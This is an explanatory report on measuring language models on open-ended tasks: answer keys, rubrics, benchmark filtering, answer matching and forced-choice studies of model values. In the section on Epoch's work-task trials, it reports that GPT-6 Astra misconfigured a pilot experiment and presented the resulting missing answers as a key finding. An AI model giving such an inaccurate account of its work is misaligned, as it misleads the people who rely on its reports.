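# Measuring AI behaviour on open-ended tasks that have many acceptable answers

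## Tasks with one right answer and tasks with many

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers test what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its replies. Many of the best-known test sets, called benchmarks, use questions with a fixed answer key, such as sums, dates, names and multiple-choice biology questions. But people also ask chatbots for birthday messages, travel plans and opinions on whether to take a job. Nobody can write such an answer key for these requests, because two good replies may have almost nothing in common.

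A uniquely answerable item is a test question for which a competent grader would accept exactly one answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. For example, the only acceptable answer to "How many divisors does 196 have?" is nine. An open-ended task is one for which a competent grader would accept many answers that differ in content, not only in wording.

Small changes to a question can move it from one class to the other. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight categories. They use "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of a task with one verifiably correct answer, and "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has about twenty correct answers, as an example of a task with many. Even the first question has a single answer only once the test-maker has decided what "largest"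 means, because Mexico is the largest by population and Argentina by area.

### Four kinds of task

Researchers often call a question open-ended if the model answers in free text instead of picking from a list. This usage groups together four situations that a grader has to handle differently.

Some questions have one right answer that can be worded in different ways. If asked who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, people can correctly answer "Mark Twain" or "Samuel Clemens", since both names refer to the same man. The grader only has to recognise the answer. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, lists many accepted variants of each answer. Other test-makers use a second language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but this introduces new errors. In a human check of 100 outputs, *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that the model Qwen3-32B consistently marked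 correct answers as incorrect.

Other questions have several correct answers that mean different things. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, give the example "Name three cities in Europe". They call a reworded answer "equivalent" and a different but correct list "alternative-correct", and they rank both equal to an exact match. Their scoring formula shows how hard it is to follow that ranking with a single reference answer. The method turns the reference and the model's answer into statements, and a classifier estimates whether each statement follows from the other. A statement that follows scores 1, an unrelated one 0.3 and a contradiction 0. The direction from reference to answer gets 85% of the weight and the reverse gets 15%.

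Suppose the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid are cities in Europe". A model that names only Paris and Rome has left out a city, but its statement follows from the reference, so a strict classifier gives it a score of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. A model that names Oslo, Vienna and Lisbon answers the question fully, but its statement neither follows from the reference nor implies it, so it scores 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.30. A classifier that drew on general knowledge of geography might do better. The formula works well for answers that vary in wording. On 7,827 test examples, it scored the better of two answers higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences.

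*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Write a metaphor about time" as a test case. The request has no correct answer, but replies still differ in quality. "Time is a river" is serviceable but worn, "time is what a clock measures" is hardly a metaphor, and a fresh image that fits would be better than both. Still, a grader has no best metaphor about time to compare the others with, and several very different ones could share the top mark.

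Finally, reasonable people disagree about how to answer some requests because their values differ. Suppose someone spends the afternoon cooking for a friend, the meal is bad, and the friend asks a chatbot what to say when the cook wants to know how it was. The chatbot could suggest saying that the dish was far too salty, so that the next guests get a better meal, or it could suggest thanking the cook for the effort and not mentioning the salt. Two graders may agree on the effects of each reply and still rank them in opposite orders because one values honesty more and the other values kindness more. If half the graders give the blunt reply five out of five and the other half give it one, the average is three, which no grader gave.

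The metaphor task and the dinner task are not sharply distinct, because preferring plain images to ornate ones is close to holding a value. One way to tell such tasks apart is to ask the graders to agree on what a good reply should achieve before they grade. Two graders may agree that a metaphor should be fresh and fitting but still disagree about whether a given one is. The graders of the dinner advice cannot agree on what the advice should achieve.

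Some evidence suggests that sorting questions before grading the answers improves the grading. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to separate "factoid" questions, such as a request for the five tallest mountains and their average height, from "non-factoid" ones, such as a request for a joke built on homophones. Both invite free text, but the average height is 8,609.2 metres however the answer is worded. The method then checks factoid answers for key points from a reference, and ranks non-factoid answers using five sample answers of graded quality. On 683 Chinese-language questions, its rankings scored 45.3 for agreement with human rankings, where 100 means identical order. The score was 41.5 when a model ranked the answers to every question in the same way, and 47.7 when people sorted the questions before the method was applied. These gains are modest, and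 the division is coarse, since it puts requests for jokes and for dinner advice in the same class.

### A boundary case: writing a program

Two programmers asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers may write different code. One might repeatedly swap neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both programs turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A grader can run each program on a few hundred lists and compare its output with the correctly sorted lists.

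Whether the task has one answer or many therefore depends on what counts as the answer. The user receives a program, and many different programs would be acceptable, so the task is open-ended by the definition above, even though each check on the program's output has exactly one right result. A task can have many acceptable answers and still be easy to grade, so it helps to separate the number of acceptable answers from the ease of verifying them. Jain and colleagues place their eight categories along a range of verifiability for this reason. Naming a Spanish-speaking country has several acceptable answers, all of which can be checked. A room design for comfort and low energy use can be only partly checked, and a riddle cannot be checked in that sense at all.

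Real programming requests seldom involve only things that tests can check. For example, one user in the chatbot logs that Jiang and colleagues studied asked, "How do I code an online forum using LAMP?" (LAMP is a standard bundle of web-server software). Tests can show whether the forum stores a post. The code can be more or less readable, but there is no single best version. The forum's future users may never agree on whether it should allow anonymous posts, for the same sort of reason that the dinner guests disagreed.

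### Convergent and divergent thinking

In the 1950s the psychologist J. P. Guilford drew a similar distinction between convergent and divergent thinking. Jaarsveld and Lachmann (2017), in *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving*, define convergent thinking as applying conventional and logical strategies to stored information to reach an already known answer. Divergent thinking combines available information in unexpected ways to produce new approaches and original ideas.

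Each kind of task has a standard test, and *Influence of Analytic Processing on Divergent and Convergent Thinking Tasks* describes the most common pair. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a brick. In the Remote Associates Task, they see three words and look for a fourth that goes with each of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", only "cheese" is scored as correct.

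The number of acceptable answers to a task does not reliably show whether it measures convergent or divergent thinking. *Beyond two modes of thought* points to a difficulty with defining the two kinds of thinking by the number of solutions. Researchers commonly hold that a demanding creative problem needs both kinds, but one problem cannot have both a single solution and several. In Guilford's own data, tests of divergent production also correlated with factors from convergent tests.

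Jaarsveld and Lachmann built a task to draw on both abilities at once. Participants fill an empty three-by-three grid with a pattern puzzle that another person could solve. One score, for the puzzle's logical complexity, correlated with a standard intelligence test. Another, for the originality and variety of its components, correlated with a standard creativity test. The two scores did not correlate with each other. A single open-ended task thus gave evidence about either ability, depending on how the researchers scored it. The number of acceptable answers to a task therefore does not establish what processes someone uses to perform it.

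### The vocabulary of grading

Grading has a small technical vocabulary, and the bad dinner can serve to explain it.

A construct is a quality that a test-maker wants to measure, such as moral judgement or originality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure directly. A test of moral judgement can only collect indicators of it, such as scores for advice about dinner.

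A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another judge makes it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as graders, describes reliability under repetition as the stability of scores over time. If three graders give the same dinner advice one, three and five points, reliability between judges is low.

Validity is how well a score supports a conclusion about the construct. Shepard (2016), citing the joint testing standards of three American associations in education and psychology, ties validity to a proposed use of the score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Graders might agree perfectly on how polite each piece of dinner advice is, but their marks would still be poor evidence of a model's moral judgement. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on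 language model benchmarks, found that key concepts often lacked a proper definition or a sound way of measuring them.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to check an answer. A rubric for the dinner advice might give four points for dealing with the friend's question, three for a specific remark about the food and three for not recommending anything untrue. By including the last criterion, the rubric's writer has already chosen to favour honesty.

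A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, with or without a rubric. Researchers use these judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Yotkova and colleagues list known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions and biases related to the length and position of answers.

### One answer and the spread of answers

A rubric or a judge normally scores one answer at a time, which hides faults that appear only across many answers. One example from Jain and colleagues is the request "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice". "Four" is an acceptable reply each time, but a model that gives it a hundred times out of a hundred is not imitating a die.

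A grade is a function *g*(*q*, *a*) of a request *q* and one answer *a*. The spread is the probability *p*(*a* | *q*) that the model gives each possible answer to that request, and an evaluator can estimate it only by sending the request many times. Neither quantity determines the other. For example, fifty metaphors for time might each earn four points out of five even if all fifty compare time to a river. Jiang and colleagues observed something close to this.

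The right amount of spread depends on the task. Jain and colleagues want no spread in answers to factual questions that have one right answer, different methods but the same result in mathematics, and different plots or settings in stories. They warn that a model pushed towards variety in the wrong place could misrepresent historical events. For the dinner advice, a grade measures how good a single reply is by somebody's standard, while the spread shows whether thousands of guests with the same problem would all get the same advice.

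### How common open-ended requests are

The most useful count of open-ended and closed queries comes from Jiang and colleagues. They started from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and kept non-toxic English queries of 15 to 200 characters that were addressed to GPT-4 models. That left 37,426 single-turn queries, meaning requests taken without any later exchange. They then had GPT-4o judge whether each query asked for something meaningful and whether it called for one specific answer or allowed several. GPT-4o classified 26,070 queries (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 (about 24%) as closed. The open-ended queries form the core of a dataset called Infinity-Chat.

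The accompanying taxonomy has six main categories and 17 subcategories, and a query can fall under several. Creative content accounts for 58.0% of the open-ended queries, requests for help with solving a problem for 19.3%, brainstorming for 15.2%, personal advice for 4.1%, and openly value-laden questions for 2.3%. These shares are approximate because human annotators agreed with the automatic labels only 74.7% of the time, and labelling errors matter most for the smallest categories.

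Jiang and colleagues also had people check the sorting. Three participants judged each of 100 queries from the open-ended set, and the majority called 89 of them open-ended. At that rate, about 23,200 of the 26,070 queries would be open-ended, still 62% of the candidates. However, the 100 queries were selected as representative, and the check did not cover the queries that GPT-4o had called closed. Participants also estimated how many reasonable answers each query allowed, choosing "more than 20" in 35% of cases and "fewer than 3" in 19%. Some queries received both answers, so people can disagree about how many acceptable answers a query has.

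GPT-4o also classified queries as "open-ended" more loosely than this report does. The published examples include requests to paraphrase a sentence, where acceptable replies differ mainly in wording. The model also rewrote unclear queries as it sorted them, so some of the dataset differs slightly from what users typed.

The filters also leave out other languages and conversations in which a user narrows a request over several turns, and the whole sample comes from the period when people were talking to GPT-4. The length limit probably raises the open-ended share, because longer requests tend to carry more conditions, and each condition shrinks the set of acceptable answers. For example, GPT-4o counted a request for an email to someone called Kathy as closed because the user had already specified everything the email should say.

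## How selecting questions with one right answer changes what a test measures

About 70% of the chatbot requests that Jiang and colleagues sorted were open-ended, so a test built only from questions with one right answer leaves out most of what people ask. Such a test might still be a good guide to how a model handles the rest. The argument that it is a poor guide has four steps:

1. Test-makers tend to keep questions that they can grade cheaply and on which graders agree.
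2. These questions differ systematically from the other tasks that the test is meant to represent.
3. A model's performance on the two sorts of task can come apart.
4. Scores on the kept questions can therefore mislead about the tasks as a whole.

Selecting questions with one right answer changes what a test measures only if the kept questions differ from the discarded ones in a way that affects how well models do. A nurse who takes blood only from the left arm is also selecting a sample, but the blood in the right arm is the same.

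### How test-makers select

Test-makers are open about preferring questions that are easy to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that question writers for two recent benchmarks, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, were asked for "single, indisputable, short answers". Dawn Song announced another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, with the words "No vibes. No human judges. Fully reproducible." (quoted in the newsletter *AI #172*). Its makers took tasks from real projects in 55 occupations and converted each into something they could grade objectively. Some parts of a job are easier to convert than others. Unlike a lawyer's calculation of damages, her advice on whether to settle has no checkable result.

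*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set out to move away from exam questions, but it also favoured questions with one right answer. The project started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and used simple rules about age, views and votes to cut them to 33,916. A language model then judged each question on five criteria, including whether its true answer was objective and verifiable. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. The model also removed questions that looked too easy, so the objectivity criterion accounts for only part of the cut. Still, that criterion should have excluded a question about which of two novels treats grief more truthfully, however many people wanted an answer.

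Test writers can also explicitly require agreement on the answer. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. They changed or removed any question on which native speakers did not reach consensus. A question about a custom that two towns explain differently would probably have been changed or removed.

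Filtering out questions that experts disagree about makes a test more reliable. On such questions, a model that gives a sensible answer may lose the mark by bad luck, so the test partly measures the taste of whoever wrote the answer key. But removing these questions also means the test covers a different set of tasks.

### What the filters remove

Chandak and colleagues wanted to ask models multiple-choice questions without showing the options. They started with MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions across many academic subjects. Many of these questions make no sense without the options ("Which of the following is correct?"), so the researchers used a language model to screen them out, leaving about 5,500. They then drew 800 of the remaining questions, balanced by subject, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand. They kept the 493 that both thought were specific enough to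 answer without options and had a single correct answer.

The numbers of law, psychology and history questions fell markedly. The earlier, automatic screening had also favoured engineering, maths, physics and chemistry, where answers are often numbers. Some questions were removed because they were vague, so the requirement for one right answer does not explain the whole loss. But that requirement still changed the mix of subjects, even though every question came from a test with an answer key. It would probably change the mix of chatbot users' requests more, because those requests have not been prepared for a test.

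A filter for agreement can change what a test measures without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a test-maker collects 1,000 questions. Of these, 800 are factual, and a competent grader gives the standard answer 95% of the time. Another 100 are easy dilemmas, on which 90% of graders favour the same answer. The last 100 are hard dilemmas, on which graders split evenly between two answers. Three graders answer every question independently, and the test-maker keeps a question only if all three give the same answer. A hard dilemma therefore has a 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25 chance of being kept.

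| Invented question type | Collected | Chance that all three agree | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 800 | 0.86 | 686 |
| Easy dilemma | 100 | 0.73 | 73 |
| Hard dilemma | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |

Keeping only the questions on which the three graders agree reduces dilemmas from 20% of the collection to 12.5% of the test, and hard dilemmas from 10% to about 3%. The 25 hard dilemmas that remain are as contested as the 75 removed, because the graders agreed on them by chance. The graders' answers still become the key, so a model that sides with the other half of the population loses the mark.

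Now suppose that model A scores 90 on factual questions and 60 on dilemmas, while model B scores 85 and 90. On the full collection A averages 84 and B averages 86. On the filtered test A gets 86.3 and B gets 85.6, so the order reverses. In general, if dilemmas make up a share *w* of the domain and *w′* of the test, and a model scores *F* on factual questions and *V* on dilemmas, then

filtered score − full score = (*w* − *w′*)(*F* − *V*).

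For model A, the error is 0.075 × 30, or 2.25 points. The error is zero if the filter doesn't change the share of each kind of question, or if the model is equally good at both kinds. The formula assumes that the dilemmas the filter keeps are as hard for the model as the ones it discards. The filter in the example favoured easy dilemmas, so the real error could be larger.

### Evidence that performance comes apart

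Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needed judgement.

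One of the failures would be hard to catch with an answer key. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Each number in such a write-up could be correct, so a grader has to notice that the conclusion rests on a mistake in the set-up.

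Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The index alone would have given no reason to prefer either model for this work.

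The argument predicts this kind of gap, but open-endedness is not the only possible cause. Two models can tie on an index and still differ by subject. For the previous generation, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the newer models differ by subject in a similar way, part of the 17-point gap may reflect what Epoch's staff happen to work on. The October results also fit the index rather well, since two models with nearly equal index scores got equal scores on the work tasks.

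Models rank differently on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, although it did badly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. Epoch's selection is also biased. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the average for the remaining tasks understates how much of the original workload a model can do. Readers therefore need to check which tasks were left out of tests of realistic work, as they do with exams.

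### Keeping the task but narrowing the key

A test-maker can also keep open-ended tasks but grade them as if each had only one right answer. The test then still has the right mix of tasks, but the score on each one is wrong because the grader rejects good answers that aren't in the answer key.

Software benchmarks are prone to rejecting correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real fault in a program, asks for a fix and runs prewritten tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI notes on its September 2026 page about the benchmark. A test can do this if it checks for something the request didn't specify. Suppose a user asks for an error message when a file is missing, and the test checks for the original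 programmer's wording, "File not found". A fix that prints "No such file" does what the user asked but fails the test.

An answer key that is too narrow can also change how models rank, because some write more conventional code than others. In another invented example, two models each repair 80 out of 100 faults. The tests accept every repair that resembles the original programmer's, but only half of the other correct ones. One model produces 70 conventional repairs and 10 unusual ones, and scores 75. The other produces 40 of each and scores 60, a 15-point gap due only to style.

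The coding company Cognition offers an alternative in FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026. It grades a proposed change by whether the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, would accept it into the code. More than 20 maintainers built the first version of FrontierCode and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to the newsletter issue *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses*. That version accepted several valid solutions, penalised unnecessary changes, and checked whether the tests a model wrote would catch real faults.

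When graders ask whether a maintainer would merge a repair, a working repair in an unfamiliar style can now pass, but one that ignores the project's conventions can fail. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1%. A maintainer may decline working code for many reasons, so this score does not estimate how often the model's code works. Two maintainers may also disagree, so this approach loses some of the reliability that made automatic tests attractive.

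### What the options give away

Multiple choice is the usual way to get a single gradable answer to a question that people could answer in many words. Chandak and colleagues argue that it replaces producing an answer with the easier task of telling a right answer from wrong ones. A test-taker can sometimes pick out the right answer without understanding the question.

To see how often a model can pick the correct option without seeing the question, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another.

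| Benchmark | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

One question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options have the unit J/K, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the others. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by models are easier to spot. Trying to clean up a benchmark can also make the problem worse. Other researchers made a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, partly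 to remove such clues, but the trained model scored 93% on the subset and 87% on the original.

These figures measure how many clues the options contain, not how much models rely on them. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options, and a model that can also read the question may ignore the clues. Stronger evidence of reliance comes from giving models the same questions with and without options.

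### The answer-matching study

In answer matching, the model under test receives only the question and replies in its own words. A second language model receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and checks whether the reply matches the reference. The reply may add detail but must cover everything in the reference, so the reply "Labrador" would match the reference "dog", but not the reverse. A numerical reply must be within 1% of the reference.

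Chandak and colleagues compared this with other methods by a statistic called Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the share of replies on which two methods agree, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two methods mark replies correct at an average rate *m*, then *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The correction matters because a useless grader can agree with the truth quite often. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a grader marks every answer correct. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

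The first comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because a program can check the answers exactly. Answer matching by a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, agreed almost perfectly with the program (π = 0.97). DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with a reference answer but only 0.72 without one. Agreement for multiple choice was 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, Qwen2.5-7B received credit for a problem that it could not solve without the answer choices.

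In one variant, the model judged each option separately, without seeing the others. This gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it often credited the wrong questions. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed this.

The second comparison used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. No program can check these answers, so two of the researchers graded replies from four models against the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. On the questions left after filtering (493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond), the best models at matching replies to reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Language-model judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judge's errors were wrong answers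 marked correct.

Removing the answer options also changed how the models ranked. Among 17 models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher when they had to answer in their own words, while R1 Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2 ranked lower. Some of these shifts were statistically significant. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model tested got 60%. All of these models are now old, so the change in ranking matters more than the exact order.

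### Why matching needs a reference answer

Grading is easier with a reference answer, because the grader only has to recognise whether the reply means the same thing and doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Without a reference, the grader has to work out whether the reply is true, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question.

Comparing an answer with a reference is safe only if the reference covers every acceptable answer. If a question has several correct answers and the key holds only one, as when a question asks for three European cities, a mismatch doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A test-maker can list every Spanish-speaking country, but no one can list every acceptable metaphor about time. For advice on a dishonest business partner, people would disagree about which answers belong on the list.

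A task with many answers needs no matching if a grader can check each reply directly, as with the sorting program. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover questions with several correct answers, and they suggest rubrics or running the code for tasks that matching does not suit. Their method corrects one distortion, the help that answer options give. But they applied it after the filter had removed many of the law, psychology and history questions, so on its own it does not correct the other distortion and may add to it.

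### The case for closed tests

The strongest defence of closed tests is that they can be reliable and informative despite what they leave out. With an answer key, every laboratory can give the same replies the same score at little expense, while two people who grade an essay often disagree. Models that do well on closed tests also often do well on open-ended tasks, presumably because both draw on the same general ability. If that correlation is high enough, selecting only questions with one right answer is harmless.

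Multiple-choice results are reproducible only while everyone uses the same layout. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions about images from five benchmarks. They combined four ways of labelling the options (such as A, B, C or 1, 2, 3), four ways of punctuating the labels and three ways of separating the options, which produced 48 layouts with the same meaning. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel any position bias. On one benchmark, a model called LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first when the layout changed, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points between layouts. Results on the other benchmarks were steadier, and on two of them the top model never changed. A laboratory can therefore reproduce its own ranking exactly by keeping its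 layout, but another laboratory that uses brackets instead of full stops may get a different ranking.

Evidence is mixed on whether scores on questions with one right answer correlate with scores on open-ended ones. Rosenthal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings on questions about images. The Igbo study used the same questions in both formats. With everything in English, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time and AfriqueQwen 14B 99.5%. Native speakers then graded 1,415 short written answers to a sample of 59 questions and found that most models' answers lacked accurate and detailed cultural knowledge even in English. The written task was harder by design because it also asked for an explanation, but the multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that there was almost nothing left to learn. In moral reasoning, scores on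 maths and science tests did not predict scores on the MoReBench benchmark.

Large differences between models persist when the format changes. In Rosenthal and colleagues' tests of larger models on one benchmark, GPT-5.2-mini beat the smaller GPT-5.2-nano in all 48 layouts. When two models were closer, the winner could depend on the layout. Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat the 7B version in 41 layouts and lost in seven. A correlation computed over models of very different strength mostly reflects the large differences, so it gives little help to someone choosing between two leading models, who needs to know whether a small difference also holds on open-ended work.

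The defence also works better for abilities than for values. General ability might well carry over from physics problems to planning a research project, so a physics score is some evidence of how good the plan will be. It is much less clear why a physics score would predict whether a model favours honesty or kindness when a friend has cooked a bad dinner, since a very capable model could write either reply equally well. Questions on which thoughtful people disagree best distinguish models with different priorities, and a filter for agreement removes those questions first. Some test-makers keep them and make the model choose from a short list of options, which creates other problems.

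Readers can judge how selection affected a benchmark only if they know what the test was supposed to cover and which questions its makers discarded. *Measuring what Matters* found that proper definitions of what a test covers are often missing, and without one nobody can say what share of the domain a filter has removed. Nie and colleagues published the number of questions left after each stage of filtering, and Chandak and colleagues published the mix of subjects before and after theirs. A reader who has such figures and a rough idea of how a model does on the discarded kind of question can use the formula above to estimate how far the score might be off.

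## What forced choice does to findings about a model's values

In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one of the listed options. Researchers who study the values of language models often use this format because it turns a question with no right answer into one a program can score. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a typical prompt, which describes two states of the world and instructs the model to respond with only "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer.

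Suppose option A is telling the cook that the bad dinner was too salty, and option B is thanking the cook for the effort. Four different models could answer A, and the researcher would record the same letter for all of them. One favours honesty in almost any situation, and another leans towards it very slightly. A third has no preference and picks the first option. The fourth would recommend A if the cook were about to serve the same dish to new guests and B otherwise, but the question omits that detail.

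Repeating the question recovers some of the lost information, since a strong preference for A should produce that answer more often than a weak one. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option should give each label half of the probability. But an even split can have other causes. A model that always takes the first option also reaches 50% if the researcher swaps the order in half of the trials, and so might a model whose answer depends on missing facts. Many studies also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so a model that leans 51 to 49 gives the same answer nearly every time.

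### The Political Compass study

Early studies of models' political values often used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire for people. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

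In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. The researchers then gave the test's propositions to ten models of the time without that instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals.

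Stronger instructions made some models comply more and others less. The Llama 2 models complied when told to answer only with the label, but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any of the instructions. A study that reports only valid answers will therefore include or exclude models according to how they respond to pressure.

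The valid answers also changed with small differences in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's two most distant results were further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

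When the researchers asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. If the multiple-choice options had only added noise, some should have moved that way, so it is more likely that at least one format pulls answers in a particular direction. The free-text prompts removed the list of options but still told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have written without that instruction.

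### Ranking countries by the value of a life

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to argue that language models develop coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as models get bigger. Their prompts made a model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 lives in Nigeria. They estimated exchange rates between lives in different countries from these choices. By these rates, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The paper described such patterns as deeply ingrained biases.

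Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this finding depended on the lack of a neutral option. They used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 11 countries, and asked it to compare saving one person from each of two countries. One version of the prompt had a four-point scale (strongly prefer A, somewhat prefer A, somewhat prefer B, strongly prefer B). The other added a midpoint, "No preference". They tried every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, for a total of 330 ratings per scale.

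To compare the scales, they converted each rating *r* on a scale with *k* points to a number from 0 to 1:

converted rating = (*r* − 1) / (*k* − 1).

On the five-point scale, "No preference" is scored as (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The four-point scale has no answer worth 0.5. Its middle answers are scored as 0.33 and 0.67, so an indifferent model can average 0.5 only if its answers in the two directions cancel out.

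On a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On a four-point scale without that option, the scores differed and produced a ranking of countries. A reader who saw only the four-point results would conclude that the model values some nationalities above others, while the five-point results suggest that it values them equally.

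Forced choice can produce a ranking even when a model values the options equally. Suppose a model treats all lives as equal but, when it has to choose, somewhat prefers whichever country comes first in the alphabet. Chile then beats Ghana and Japan, and Ghana beats Japan. On the four-point scale, Chile averages 0.67, Ghana 0.50 and Japan 0.33. The ranking is reliable, because it stays the same when the options are swapped or the questions are repeated, but it is not valid evidence of how the model values lives.

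For the same reason, consistent choices cannot settle the dispute. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven recent models and four kinds of outcome, including countries and policies. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94.4% of the others, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. Forced answers are therefore far from random, but the alphabetical model would score 100% on this check. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted preferences and the models' behaviour, so a ranking that predicts further forced choices may not predict much about other behaviour.

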